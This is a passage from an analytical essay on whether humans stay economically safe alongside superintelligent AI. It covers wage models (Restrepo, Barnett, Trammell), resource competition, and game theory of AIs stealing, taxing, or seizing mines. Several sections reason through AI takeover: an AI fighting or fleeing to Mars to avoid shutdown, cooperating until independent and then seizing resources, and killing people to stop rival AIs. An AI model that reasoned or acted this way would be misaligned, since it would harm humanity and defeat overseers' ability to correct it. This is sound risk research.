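This is a good reason to expect some protection while chips are scarce, but it is little help in predicting how long that will last. Rock's Law concerns the cost of a factory, and each new factory can produce far more computing power than the last. Figures in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) imply that the world's computing power grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), even with a fixed number of chips, computing stays expensive only while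 demand is high enough to use all their capacity.

When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added a preface that gave the exception more weight. It describes the economic danger as AI taking so much land and energy that people have too little, and it calls for some legal limit on what data centres can use. Such a law would protect people's supply, as the missing cable does. The law, rather than comparative advantage, would then keep people fed, and comparative advantage would make them better off only once they had the energy to work.

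### Machines as a growing population

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz start from the case where people and machines need the same scarce resources. An article from the Darden School of Business, where Korinek taught, explains that people use food and machines use electricity, but in economic terms both consume scarce resources to maintain themselves and both supply labour. Machines that are far more productive could command a growing share of those resources, until most people fell below subsistence.

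The mechanism is the one Thomas Malthus described for human populations, which grew until there was barely enough food for each person, except that here the growing population is made up of machines. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that technology keeps getting better at turning energy and materials into more AI, while human biology changes very little. At first people may gain a lot from trade, because the AIs mostly need things like silicon that people hardly use. Later the AIs bid up the price of land and energy, which people also need. The human population could then fall even without starvation, because people may decide they can't afford children.

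People would begin this process owning much of the land and energy, and Korinek and Stiglitz worry that people would sell it. AIs may be more patient than people and able to earn more from the same resources, so they could offer a tempting price. Engineers who sell 60 units of energy a week still have energy to sell the next week, but if they sell the power station and spend the money, they have to buy energy at 20 designs a unit. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest that it may be necessary to stop people from selling such resources to AIs, or to give people permanent rights to use some energy. Both remedies assume that the AIs respect property rights.

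### Restrepo on what human work is worth

Restrepo works out what happens to wages if AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. In the simplest version of the model, total output eventually becomes

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the amount of computing it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Human work is worth exactly the computing it saves. In the repair example, an hour of the AI's time yields 20 designs and an engineer's hour saves 0.4 of one, so the wage is 20 × 0.4 = 8 designs.

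The AI does every kind of work instead of specialising, which seems to contradict Ricardo. Restrepo explains this by the different rates at which the two sides grow. If AIs made only designs and people did only repairs, the number of designs would rise as computing grew, while the number of repairs stayed the same. An economy that can't grow without more repairs has to use some of its computing for them. Once it does, the AI's cost of doing a repair sets the price people can charge for one.

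Restrepo calls this kind of work a bottleneck and distinguishes it from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow. People might keep supplementary jobs indefinitely, but their pay would be lower than the cost of the computing needed to replace them, because otherwise AI would take over those jobs too.

The share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, or about 10²⁸ for ten billion people, while the world's computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Workers can still earn a good income because total income is so large. Restrepo proves that if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages are at least as high as they were before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive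 economy has to pay them at least that much on average.

Restrepo concedes that this argument fails when production also needs other finite inputs, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, total income from wages, land and energy would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor."

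That "we" includes people in very different positions. When the market priced the engineers out, the engineers and the power company together had far more designs than before, but the company had all of them. AI could likewise make people richer as a group while leaving some of them unable to afford food.

### How much a fixed input matters

Barnett uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ.

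L is labour, including AIs that can replace people, K is capital such as factories and tools, W is land or another fixed input, and A is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by n⁻ᶜ. With c = 0.1, a millionfold increase would cut wages to about a quarter. A fourfold improvement in technology would offset that.

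Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for some years but not forever, because technology must eventually approach physical limits. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

The economist Philip Trammell agrees that wages reliably fall if machines can perfectly replace people and a fixed input makes each additional worker less productive. But he thinks the effect of natural resources is weak at present, because only a small share of output pays for them. That is reassuring about modest growth but less informative about a millionfold increase, particularly if people and AIs find it hard to make do with less land or energy. In that case the share paid for those inputs would rise, and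 wages would fall further than Barnett's formula implies.

### Imperfect substitutes and human-made goods

Maxwell Tabarrok replies that people are not perfect substitutes for AI and can therefore specialise alongside it. Machines now do almost everything people did for a living in 1800, yet workers still receive 50–60% of income. Less skilled workers' incomes have also risen, despite growing competition from millions of people who are better than them at every job.

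This is evidence against the idea that more capable competitors must make a worker's labour worthless, though Tabarrok accepts that higher wages are not guaranteed. However, those competitors were human, and each needed about as much food as the worker did, so an employer could not use one worker's food to support ten better ones. With AI, something like that might be possible.

Imperfect substitution would help people most where AI needs a great deal of computing to match them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies this to physical work, which is easy for people and has been hard for machines. Suppose a repair took the AI 5 hours instead of 0.2. An engineer's hour would then save 10 hours of the AI's time and be worth up to 200 designs, so the engineers could easily give 20 designs for a unit of energy. They would keep this advantage as long as repairs remained that hard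 for the AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will longest keep work that draws on physical experience or is hard to measure, such as checking what AIs produce, but it treats part of this advantage as provisional.

Trammell shows that imperfect substitution may not be enough if tools can move to other uses. In a simple version of the example, machines working alone produce A·K₁, and people with tools produce √(K₂·L), where K₁ and K₂ are the amounts of capital in each use. Owners shift capital until it earns the same return in both, which gives

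K₂ = L/(4A²) and wage = 1/(4A).

If machines working alone become twice as productive, people are left with a quarter of the capital they worked with and half their wage. The wage falls because people and machines both use capital, and its owners move it to where it earns more. In this example, people and machines aren't perfect substitutes, and no input is fixed.

Some buyers also want a person to do the work. Chess engines are cheaper and stronger than any grandmaster, but top players still make a living. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, the "relational sector" is the first candidate for what will stay scarce. Restrepo is more doubtful and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child a much better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

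Even if demand for human-made goods lasts, it has to come from people, so selling these goods can spread income among them but can't bring in any from an indifferent AI. A concert, for example, doesn't help an AI calculate pi. If the engineers earn 600 designs from their energy and spend 100 of them on concert tickets, the musicians can buy 10 units of energy at 10 designs each. But if the audience owns nothing that the AI will accept in trade, the musicians can't buy any energy.

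Tabarrok expects people to own the AIs and spend the profits on one another's work. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) also expect most people to become much better off while wages collapse, because they will have other income, such as returns on investments. That is plausible as long as those who control the AIs, or the AIs themselves, honour people's claims. But an owner who contributes only permission to use the energy is less protected from seizure than an engineer whose work the AI needs.

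## When humans use resources the AI values little

People who supply nothing the AI wants might still be safe if they also own nothing it wants. Their g is zero in the comparison of v − c with g, so they would have to rely on v being small. The physicist Frank Tipler expects v to be small because people can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He predicts in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) that AIs will leave Earth and "never look back", much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley.

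The comparison is weak because some people did go back. In the early twentieth century, the British colonial government moved the Maasai off grazing land in Kenya's part of the Rift Valley to make room for settlers. Tipler also says that AIs may take apart the Moon and Mars, and an AI that had a use for them could presumably find a use for Earth too.

### What Earth would add

As Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out, an AI can use Earth and space at once, so its incentive to take Earth depends on how much Earth would add to what it gets from space, minus the resources it would use to take it. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living things on it hold 10⁸ joules on average.

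Burning all the living matter on Earth's land would yield roughly 10²² joules, and only once. Sunlight delivers about that much energy to the land in ten days, so an AI that planned to stay for years would want the ground for collecting sunlight more than the forest for fuel. The Sun gives off the same amount in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The energy in living matter would therefore be very valuable to an AI with one data centre, but only very slightly valuable to an AI with collectors all around the Sun.

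On what it takes to acquire resources, Benson-Tilsen and Soares point to how readily people have gained a surplus from Earth's. But people got much of that surplus from soil, forests and rivers, which can't resist. Their example is good evidence that energy on Earth is easy to collect, but much weaker evidence that it is easy to take from people who resist.

Abundance elsewhere can also protect people for a while, because a real AI has a limited number of machines. Suppose one crew of robots can spend a year either seizing the town's 60 megawatts or building 100 megawatts of solar panels in orbit. The AI has the crew build the panels. But the panels can power a factory that makes more crews, and the best sites fill up first. Once the next site would yield less than seizing the town, even after subtracting the losses from a fight, the AI sends a crew to the town. An AI built on Earth also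 starts out near the town and far from most other resources, so the town may not be the last resource it takes.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, estimates how much sunlight an AI would give up by sparing Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, is $77.18. Arnault would never miss that amount, but he won't necessarily send it to a stranger who asks, and an AI likewise won't necessarily spare Earth just because the loss is small.

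The stranger could try to sell Arnault a cookie for $77, but this works only if Arnault wants the cookie that much and has no cheaper way to get one. Yudkowsky grants that Ricardo's principle is correct, but points out that it assumes both sides' workers continue to exist. It doesn't show that their work is worth more than the land they live on. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay.

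To buy their sunlight, people would have to offer the AI more than it could make with that sunlight itself. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, thousands of times the power that people now use, so they could ask for much less. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on 100 watts, or 800 billion watts for everyone alive. If the Sun's output were Arnault's fortune, that would be less than a tenth of a cent. Growing food takes far more light energy than the food contains, but the total would still be a tiny share of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that wanted people to live could spare this much even in a small solar system, while an AI that didn't care would keep even this small amount for itself.

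In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Barnett objected that an AI can lose more than it gains by taking resources, even when it would lose little. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it has no reason to, because it would spend more than it gained. An AI that attacked people would have to overcome their resistance and any laws against such attacks, and other AIs might stop trusting it. Another commenter replied that an AI with advanced enough nanotechnology could kill everyone and lose almost nothing. The gain might not be trivial either, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and an AI with more energy now could get to some that it would otherwise miss.

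Whether the AI would gain by fighting humans for Earth's share of the Sun's energy then depends on whether that share is worth more than the AI would lose in the war. Both amounts are very small, and the AI's time horizon strongly affects which is larger. If it plans to use the Sun for a thousand years, Earth's share over that period is worth about 14 seconds of the AI's total output, so a war that halted its work for a minute would lose it more than it gained. Over a billion years, the same share is worth more than five months of output. However, an AI that powerful would probably not need to halt all its work to deal with people.

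### An AI that cares a little

Several readers of the essay pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Yudkowsky answered that Arnault gives to causes of his own, and there are far more possible causes than he has money for. A commenter replied that humanity differs from the billions of other possible causes because it already exists, so an AI that takes over can't avoid deciding what happens to it.

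The AI researcher Paul Christiano had made the case in more detail a year earlier, in a comment on the blog post *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023). Soares argued that an AI with no concern for people would use both the Sun and the living things on Earth. Even if it left the living things alone, they would freeze once it blocked the sunlight. Christiano guessed that the AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Most of that gain would be time, since keeping Earth livable might slow its industry by about a month. So even a faint preference about people, for or against, would outweigh the resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on protecting the environment or on honouring gods they don't believe in.

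Soares also argued that people who had built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first, so the first AI would be safer if it killed those people. Carl Shulman, who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment, replied that several AI guards for every living person would still use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

This objection works against anyone who is nearly certain that an AI would kill everyone. It doesn't support Tipler's argument, because an AI that would pay even a tenth of a cent to keep people alive is not indifferent to them. But it also shows that Yudkowsky overstates his point when he says that Arnault's wealth contributes "very little". A man who cares slightly about a stranger might give him $77 if he had $170 billion, but not if he had only $100.

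Soares doubts that the AI would care in the right way. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, once it is very capable and has reflected on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. An AI that values something similar to humans might also replace them with a version it likes better.

An AI that cares only slightly about humans is more likely to keep them alive than to preserve the world they live in now. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry boiled the oceans would take even less. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth. An AI that cares just enough to give up that last amount would scan people rather than leave them to live as they do now.

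Even these estimates assume that a month's delay hardly matters, but it would matter a great deal to an impatient AI, or to several AIs racing one another for territory. Christiano considers such a race the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, since a lead of a few days could decide who gets most of the resources. Redwood Research guesses, very speculatively, that if AIs with the wrong goals seized power, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

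### After the AI leaves

An AI might also have strategic reasons to go to space, whether or not it prefers being there. Saklakov's AI can either accept the risk of shutdown or fight to remove it. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, adds a third option of moving somewhere people can't shut it down.

Moving off Earth would take an AI decades or even centuries. Mars, which Potapov uses as an example, has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and plenty of rock, so the AI could get its bulk materials there. But for a long time it would have to import precision parts, specialised tools and spares from Earth, and a war would cut off those imports while it still depended on them. A patient AI would therefore do better to cooperate. As its own factories took over from Earth's, people would gradually lose the ability to shut it down.

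Suppose that early on, Earth's inputs would be worth 60 units to the AI, it would lose 20 units in seizing them, and its imports from Earth are worth 100. Seizing the inputs would gain it 40 but end the imports, so it cooperates. Years later, it makes everything it used to import. If the other two numbers haven't changed, it now gains 40 by seizing the inputs and loses nothing by ending trade. Potapov gives good reasons for an AI not to fight early, but they don't rule out an AI that cooperates first and fights later.

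Potapov raises this problem and answers that most of the reasons for conflict will have faded by then, because the AI will no longer be short of anything that only Earth can supply, and people will no longer control it. The point about control is convincing, since Saklakov's AI fights only to avoid shutdown. The point about resources is weaker, because an AI with an insatiable goal can use 60 more units however many it has. Distance might protect people, though. If the AI lost 45 of those 60 units moving Earth's output to where it was needed, only 15 would be left, fewer than it would use up in seizing the 60. That protection would disappear if the AI learned to ship goods with smaller losses or built its new factories on Earth.

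People may also foresee this and refuse to help build the Mars base. Potapov concedes that neither side can easily prove it will keep cooperating. But Potapov still sees a benefit in the early years, when people could study and correct the AI and make its access to critical parts depend on its behavior.

The motive to harm people might fade even if the AIs stayed. Barnett (2024), in a comment on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argued that as people lost influence, harming them would become easier for AIs but also less important. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never get in anyone's way today, but other people would have a reason to oppose them if they ran the world's major governments and had terrible policies.

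But governments and farmers took most of the land where hunter-gatherers once lived, because they had a use for it. Being harmless removes one motive for an attack and leaves the other in place. Barnett considers a similar objection about wild animals, which people kill by clearing forests without having anything against them. He gives three reasons to expect AIs to treat humans better:

- People can negotiate, trade and keep agreements, which makes them easier to accommodate than animals.
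- AIs may adopt norms that protect weaker agents, since they could one day be the weaker ones themselves.
- People may enhance their own abilities, or upload their minds to computers, and so remain part of the economy.

The ability to make agreements helps only those with something to offer, which people would lack in this case. A norm among AIs could protect outdated AIs and leave humans out. Human enhancement is more promising because it could give people something to sell again, but they would then be protected by trade rather than by their unimportance to the AI.

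### Goals that level off

So far, each extra unit has been worth as much to the AI as the one before. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs for which this isn't true. Its proposed utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. Utility starts at 0 and climbs towards 1 without ever getting there.

To apply this to the dam, let w be the AI's own electricity supply in megawatts and let α be 0.01. The AI can try to seize the town's 60 megawatts. If it fails, it loses everything it has. It should try only if the probability of failure is below

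1 − u(w)/u(w + 60).

The table compares this AI with one whose utility is simply w. It leaves out any other cost of fighting.

| AI's own supply | Highest risk accepted, linear goal | Highest risk accepted, goal that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | 60% | 48% |
| 1,000 MW | 5.7% | 0.002% |
| 10,000 MW | 0.6% | practically 0% |

The abundance argument is strongest in this case. Both AIs become more cautious as they get richer, because they have more to lose and the town still has only 60 megawatts. With a supply of 1,000 megawatts, the AI whose goal levels off would not accept even a one in 40,000 chance of disaster.

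But people have to be able to create that chance of failure, and an AI that rich may be able to stop them. If the seizure is certain to succeed, both AIs go ahead. Even with 10,000 megawatts already, the second AI would gain about 10⁻⁴⁴ in utility from taking the town's power. The gain is zero only if the AI's goal has a ceiling it has already reached.

Forethought uses the same curve to work out what people would have to pay an AI not to rebel. Suppose that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the universe, and that the AI sees a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. An AI with a linear goal would hold out for more than 98% of the universe. If α is 0.01 per dollar, the AI accepts any payment x for which

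0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

and $394 is enough. Spread out over time at 10% interest, that is about 10 cents a day. Even if α were ten thousand times smaller, the wage would be only about $1,000 a day. Like the deals Salamon describes, this one fails once a takeover is likelier to succeed than people are to pay, so Forethought mainly hopes to reach AIs that are not yet so powerful.

A curve that flattens too early causes a different problem. An AI with a much higher α would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of being paid $394. At the dam, it might never risk a coup but would divert a few megawatts whenever it was nearly sure nobody would notice.

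Yudkowsky doubts that AIs with modest goals would be the ones that matter. If a company's AI went to live in the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Training rewards persistence, and Yudkowsky compares the result to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. A commenter responded with the example of the Go program KataGo. When KataGo was far ahead and estimated that another move would hardly change its chance of winning, it passed. An opponent designed to exploit this passed too and won on a quirk of the scoring rules. A program trained only to win, rather than to win by as much as possible, can stop once it evaluates the game as won.

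Yudkowsky also argues that modest goals may not last. An AI that accepts any result above some threshold might build a much more ambitious AI to do its work, since that would also meet the threshold. Forethought's design largely avoids this because its AI always aims for the best result on its curve, and a successor that took extreme risks would do worse by that measure.

Yudkowsky raises an objection that is harder to answer. He argues that an AI's goal may have a hundred parts, and that one insatiable part is enough to make the whole AI insatiable. Suppose an AI follows Forethought's curve at the dam but also gets a trillionth of a point for every megawatt. In any test that people could afford, it would look as cautious as before. But the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁰ megawatts, worth 400 million points to this AI, while the curve can never give it more than one point. The AI would therefore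 bet everything it had on an even chance of taking the Sun. Forethought suggests training AIs on gambles of less than $1,000 and testing them on gambles of up to $100,000, but admits that even these are very far from a real chance to take over the world.

Some AIs may want things that humans can provide with few resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants its behaviour positively reinforced, and recommends that people satisfy such wishes. It also warns that this won't work indefinitely, because such AIs would still pose a high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. An AI that has everything it wants may still prefer that nobody else be able to take those things away.

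## Games of taking, taxing and trading

An AI that always wants more may still hold back because of how people would respond. Game theory studies such choices, in which each side has to anticipate what the other will do. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026, revised from a November 2025 paper) analyzes four games between people and an indifferent AI. In the running example, the AI makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. People have a weaker position in each successive game.

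### Sanctions that people would carry out

In the first game, the AI either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can accept the loss or punish the AI, for example by taking the zinc back and limiting its electricity. The AI does best if it steals and people accept the loss, less well if it buys the zinc, and worst if it steals and people punish it.

People do best when the AI trades. If it steals, they can either do nothing and suffer a harm H, or recover the zinc and impose the sanction at a loss of C. They act only if C < H. The AI foresees this, so it trades if C < H and steals if C > H.

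Suppose the theft would harm people by 30 units. The AI buys the zinc if a sanction would use up 10 units, but steals it if a sanction would use up 40, even though people can punish it.

This gives the AI a reason to steal in small amounts. If a theft harms people by 5 units and a sanction would use up 10, they don't respond, and the same is true of the next theft. Six such thefts harm them as much as the large one they would have punished. Thompson's game has only one round, so people can't punish a small theft to discourage later ones, although real people might. Thompson accepts that people may put up with some theft by AIs, much as societies put up with some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive.

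### Flight to a rival AI

An AI much stronger than any government could ignore sanctions. But it might have equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area, and people could move to one of those areas. Thompson models this as a game that repeats forever. In each period, the AI can buy zinc, steal all of it, or skim, which means taking some and leaving enough that people prefer to stay. People can then stay, try a sanction that won't work, or move some of their zinc production to a rival's area.

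Let S be what the AI gets in a period when it steals everything, T what it gets in each period by skimming, s what it gets in each later period after people have moved, and E what it gets from trade. Thompson assumes that

S > T > s > E.

People would most like to trade. They would rather stay with an AI that skims than flee, but would rather flee than stay with one that steals everything. So the AI can skim and get T in every period, or steal everything and get S once, then s in every later period because people flee. If it cares enough about the future, it skims. It never trades, but this follows from the assumption that trade gives it the smallest payoff.

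Threatening to leave works if people would take what the AI wants with them. Miners can leave, but the ore stays in the ground. If the AI could work the mine itself, s might be at least as large as T, in which case the AI would steal everything, however patient it was. The dam has the same problem, because the river would still be there if the town's engineers moved away.

Thompson thinks people are better off with several competing AIs than with one, but research on human rulers gives some reason to doubt this. In *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, Azfar and McGuire (2001) note that competing warlords leave their subjects worse off than a single dictator would. In *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, Konrad and Skaperdas find that competition between lords typically wastes everything people save by sharing protection, and can leave them worse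 off than they would be with no state.

Thompson's AIs avoid this outcome because each has a monopoly on theft in its own area and can't take anything from the other AIs. They compete for people by taking less from them. If the AIs could also fight over mines, or rob people who had just arrived, fleeing would protect people much less.

### A monopolist that taxes

If one AI is far stronger than its rivals, or the AIs collude, people cannot escape by turning to a rival. In each period of this game, the AI chooses to buy, steal everything or tax. A tax takes part of what people produce and gives them nothing in return, but leaves them enough to make further work worthwhile. After a complete theft, people have less reason to mine zinc and perhaps no tools to mine it, so the AI gets only s in later periods. Thompson ranks the four payoffs in the same order as in the game with rivals.

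Let δ be the AI's discount factor. Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T + …, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth S now and s in every later period. The AI therefore prefers to tax, or is indifferent, if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), and so

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The numerator is how much more the AI gets now by stealing than by taxing, and the denominator is how much its takings fall after a theft. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals taxes or steals.

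With S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. At 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and stealing 19, but at 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and stealing 11.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed training AIs to care only about the short term, so they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could turn a powerful AI from a taxer into a thief.

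However, an AI with a long potential lifespan won't necessarily be patient about a particular mine. It has little reason to protect future tax revenue if it expects that a rival will seize the mine next year or that people will shut the AI down.

Thompson borrows much of this reasoning from work on human rulers. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares roving bandits, who plunder and move on, with a "stationary bandit" who holds a territory and taxes it. People who expect to lose everything produce very little, so a bandit who can keep others out gets more by taking only a share. But a ruler who cares only about the next year gains by confiscating anything worth more than a year's tax on it. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) develops the theory formally and describes the ruler as having an "encompassing" stake in what the territory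 produces, which limits how much he takes.

That limit can still be very high. Suppose a town would produce 16 units a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces this by 0.16 units. At a tax rate t, the town produces 16(1 − t) units and the ruler collects 16t(1 − t). He collects the most, 4 units, at a rate of one half. The town then produces 8 units and keeps 4, a quarter of what it would have without taxes.

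The ruler also gains by spending some of his revenue on the town. He gets half of any increase in output, so he will pay for a road or a repair if each unit he spends adds more than two units to the town's output. A town that kept all its output would pay for any project that added more than one unit per unit spent.

Azfar and McGuire show that a ruler like this leaves a democratic local government with nothing useful to do. Suppose an AI taxes the town at one half and has already paid for every project that adds more than two units of output per unit spent. If the town council raises taxes by another percentage point, it collects about 0.08 units and output falls by about 0.16. Spending the 0.08 on the best remaining project only restores the lost output, and residents have paid more tax. A council that cares about its residents therefore does better to levy no tax.

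Thompson suggests that the AI might gain by committing to a fixed tax rate, because people would then invest more. But in this game nobody can hold the AI to a commitment. Olson made the same point about autocrats, whose promises are never completely credible because no court can overrule them. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) adds that even a ruler who plans for the long term may not want his subjects to prosper, since education can lead them to demand reforms and roads can help rebels reach the capital. An AI might likewise accept lower tax revenue to keep people from building anything that could threaten it.

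### Payment in advance

Suppose the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It has no future revenue to protect, so it has no reason to tax instead of stealing. Thompson argues that people could still get it to trade. The argument uses a model that the economist Peter Leeson built to explain trade with bandits in precolonial Africa.

People move first. They can mine a large surplus to sell or only what they need for themselves. If they mine a surplus, the AI steals it. If they don't, the AI has very little to steal. It can ignore them and use its effort elsewhere, for a payoff of I, or it can pay them now for zinc they promise to mine later.

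The AI's payoffs are ranked S > E > I > s, where S is now the value of stealing a surplus and s the value of stealing the little that people mine for themselves. The zinc it pays for arrives after a delay, so trade is worth only βE, where β is the discount factor for that delay. The AI pays in advance if

β ≥ I/E.

With E = 5 and I = 3, the AI pays only if β is at least 0.6. At β = 0.9, the promised zinc is worth 4.5 to the AI, which is more than I, so the AI pays. At β = 0.5, the zinc is worth only 2.5, so the AI doesn't pay and leaves people alone with barely enough to live on.

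Thompson concludes that people would always keep their promise, because otherwise the AI would take what little they had. But the game's payoffs leave out the effort people save by not mining. People who break the promise keep the whole advance and lose only what the AI then steals. If the advance is worth 5 units to them, mining takes effort worth 3, and the AI can steal only 1, they end up with 2 by keeping the promise and 4 by breaking it. An AI that foresaw this wouldn't pay the advance unless it could threaten a heavier punishment.

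The AI could also cheat by paying with batteries, collecting the zinc and then taking the batteries back. Thompson's game ends before this can happen. People would be safer asking for payment they could use up at once, such as food or medical treatment.

Payment in advance depends on an AI being unable to steal what people haven't made yet, such as refined zinc or an engineer's repairs. Ore, land and sunlight exist whether or not people work, so an AI could take them without paying. People can withhold their labour, but this gives them no leverage over an AI that wants only the mine.

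### Dividing effort between producing and fighting

The AIs that Thompson considers too strong for sanctions can steal without using any resources. Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas developed models in which both sides must divide their resources between producing goods and fighting over them. *Economics of Conflict*, by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, sets out a simple version.

Suppose an AI and a town each have 100 units of resources. The AI puts A units into fighting and the town puts in B. Whatever they don't use for fighting, they use for production, and they then divide the total output according to their strength. The AI's share is

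A/(A + B).

If the AI and the humans are equally good at producing and fighting, each side puts half its resources into fighting. Suppose each side has 100 units and puts 50 into fighting and 50 into production, for a total output of 100. If the AI moved one more unit into fighting, its share of output would rise by about half a percentage point, which is worth half a unit. But total output would fall by one unit, half of which the AI would have received. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither side has a reason to change its split.

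The table compares this case with two others.

| Situation | AI's fighting effort | Town's fighting effort | Total output | AI gets | Town gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equal | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| AI four times as productive | 42 | 83 | 250 | 83 | 167 |
| AI's fighting effort 100 times as effective | 9 | 91 | 100 | 91 | 9 |

An AI that is better at producing but no better at fighting ends up with the smaller share. Each unit of effort it puts into fighting would otherwise have produced four units of output, while the town gives up only one unit of output for the same effort, so the town puts more into fighting. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) found this inverse relation between power and economic productivity in a more general model. It also found that the two sides can avoid conflict, but that peace may mean one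 side dominates the other.

Greater productivity would therefore make an AI more willing to avoid a fight, as long as people could fight back on similar terms. But a superintelligence would probably also be much better at fighting. In the last row, the town puts nearly everything it has into defence and still loses most of the output.

Even when the two sides are equally strong and could settle, patience may lead them to fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider two periods. If the sides settle in the first, both have to arm again in the second. If they fight, the war destroys part of the resources in both periods, but the winner keeps what remains and doesn't have to arm again. With share-of-output rules like the one above, both sides prefer war if the fraction of resources that survives it is greater than

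(1 + λ)/(1 + 1.5λ),

where λ is their discount factor. With λ = 0.5, they fight if war would destroy less than about 14% of the resources. With λ = 1, they fight if it would destroy less than 20%.

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, likewise found that conflict can become more wasteful when both sides care more about the future. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, confirmed in a laboratory experiment that caring more about the future makes open conflict more likely. Patience is dangerous in these models because winning today permanently improves the winner's position, whereas in the taxation game patience protects people because theft reduces the AI's future income.

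### When the AI can run the mine itself

Olson compared a taxing ruler to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle, rather than to a wolf. But a rancher keeps cattle only as long as they are the best use of the land. Human rulers have needed people to do the work, while an AI might be able to run the mine with its own machines. Thompson's games don't include this option, so what follows extends the taxation game beyond the paper.

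Suppose the AI can take over the mine at a one-time loss of K and then earn R in every period, including the current one. K includes damage from the fight and the machines needed to replace the miners. It could also include the risk that the AI loses control of other AIs it sends to do the job. The economist Joshua Gans has raised this risk, but Thompson assumes it doesn't exist. R is what the mine earns for the AI after subtracting upkeep and what its machines could otherwise have produced.

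Taking over is worth R/(1 − δ) − K, and taxing is still worth T/(1 − δ). The AI has no reason to take over if

K ≥ (R − T)/(1 − δ).

With R = 6 and T = 4, K must be at least 40 to deter an AI with a discount factor of 0.95, but a K of about 6 is enough if the discount factor is 0.67. A more patient AI now has more reason to take control, because it loses K only once and gains two extra units in every period.

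The next table gives the value of each choice when K = 10, using the earlier values of S and s for theft.

| Discount factor | Steal | Tax | Take over | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 8 | 2 | Steal |
| 0.75 | 13 | 16 | 14 | Tax |
| 0.95 | 29 | 80 | 110 | Take over |

With these numbers, the AI taxes only if its discount factor is between about 0.67 and 0.8. This range disappears if the AI can also seize everything people have already produced when it takes over. That would give it 10 units instead of 6 in the first period, so K would have to be 4 units higher at every discount factor to deter it.

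Thompson concludes that the worst outcome for people occurs only when they can't impose sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. This is true of the games in the paper, but not once the AI can take over production. Then a patient AI, rather than an impatient one, may take everything. Leaving doesn't help people much, because the AI keeps the mine. Sanctions or other resistance could still help by raising K.

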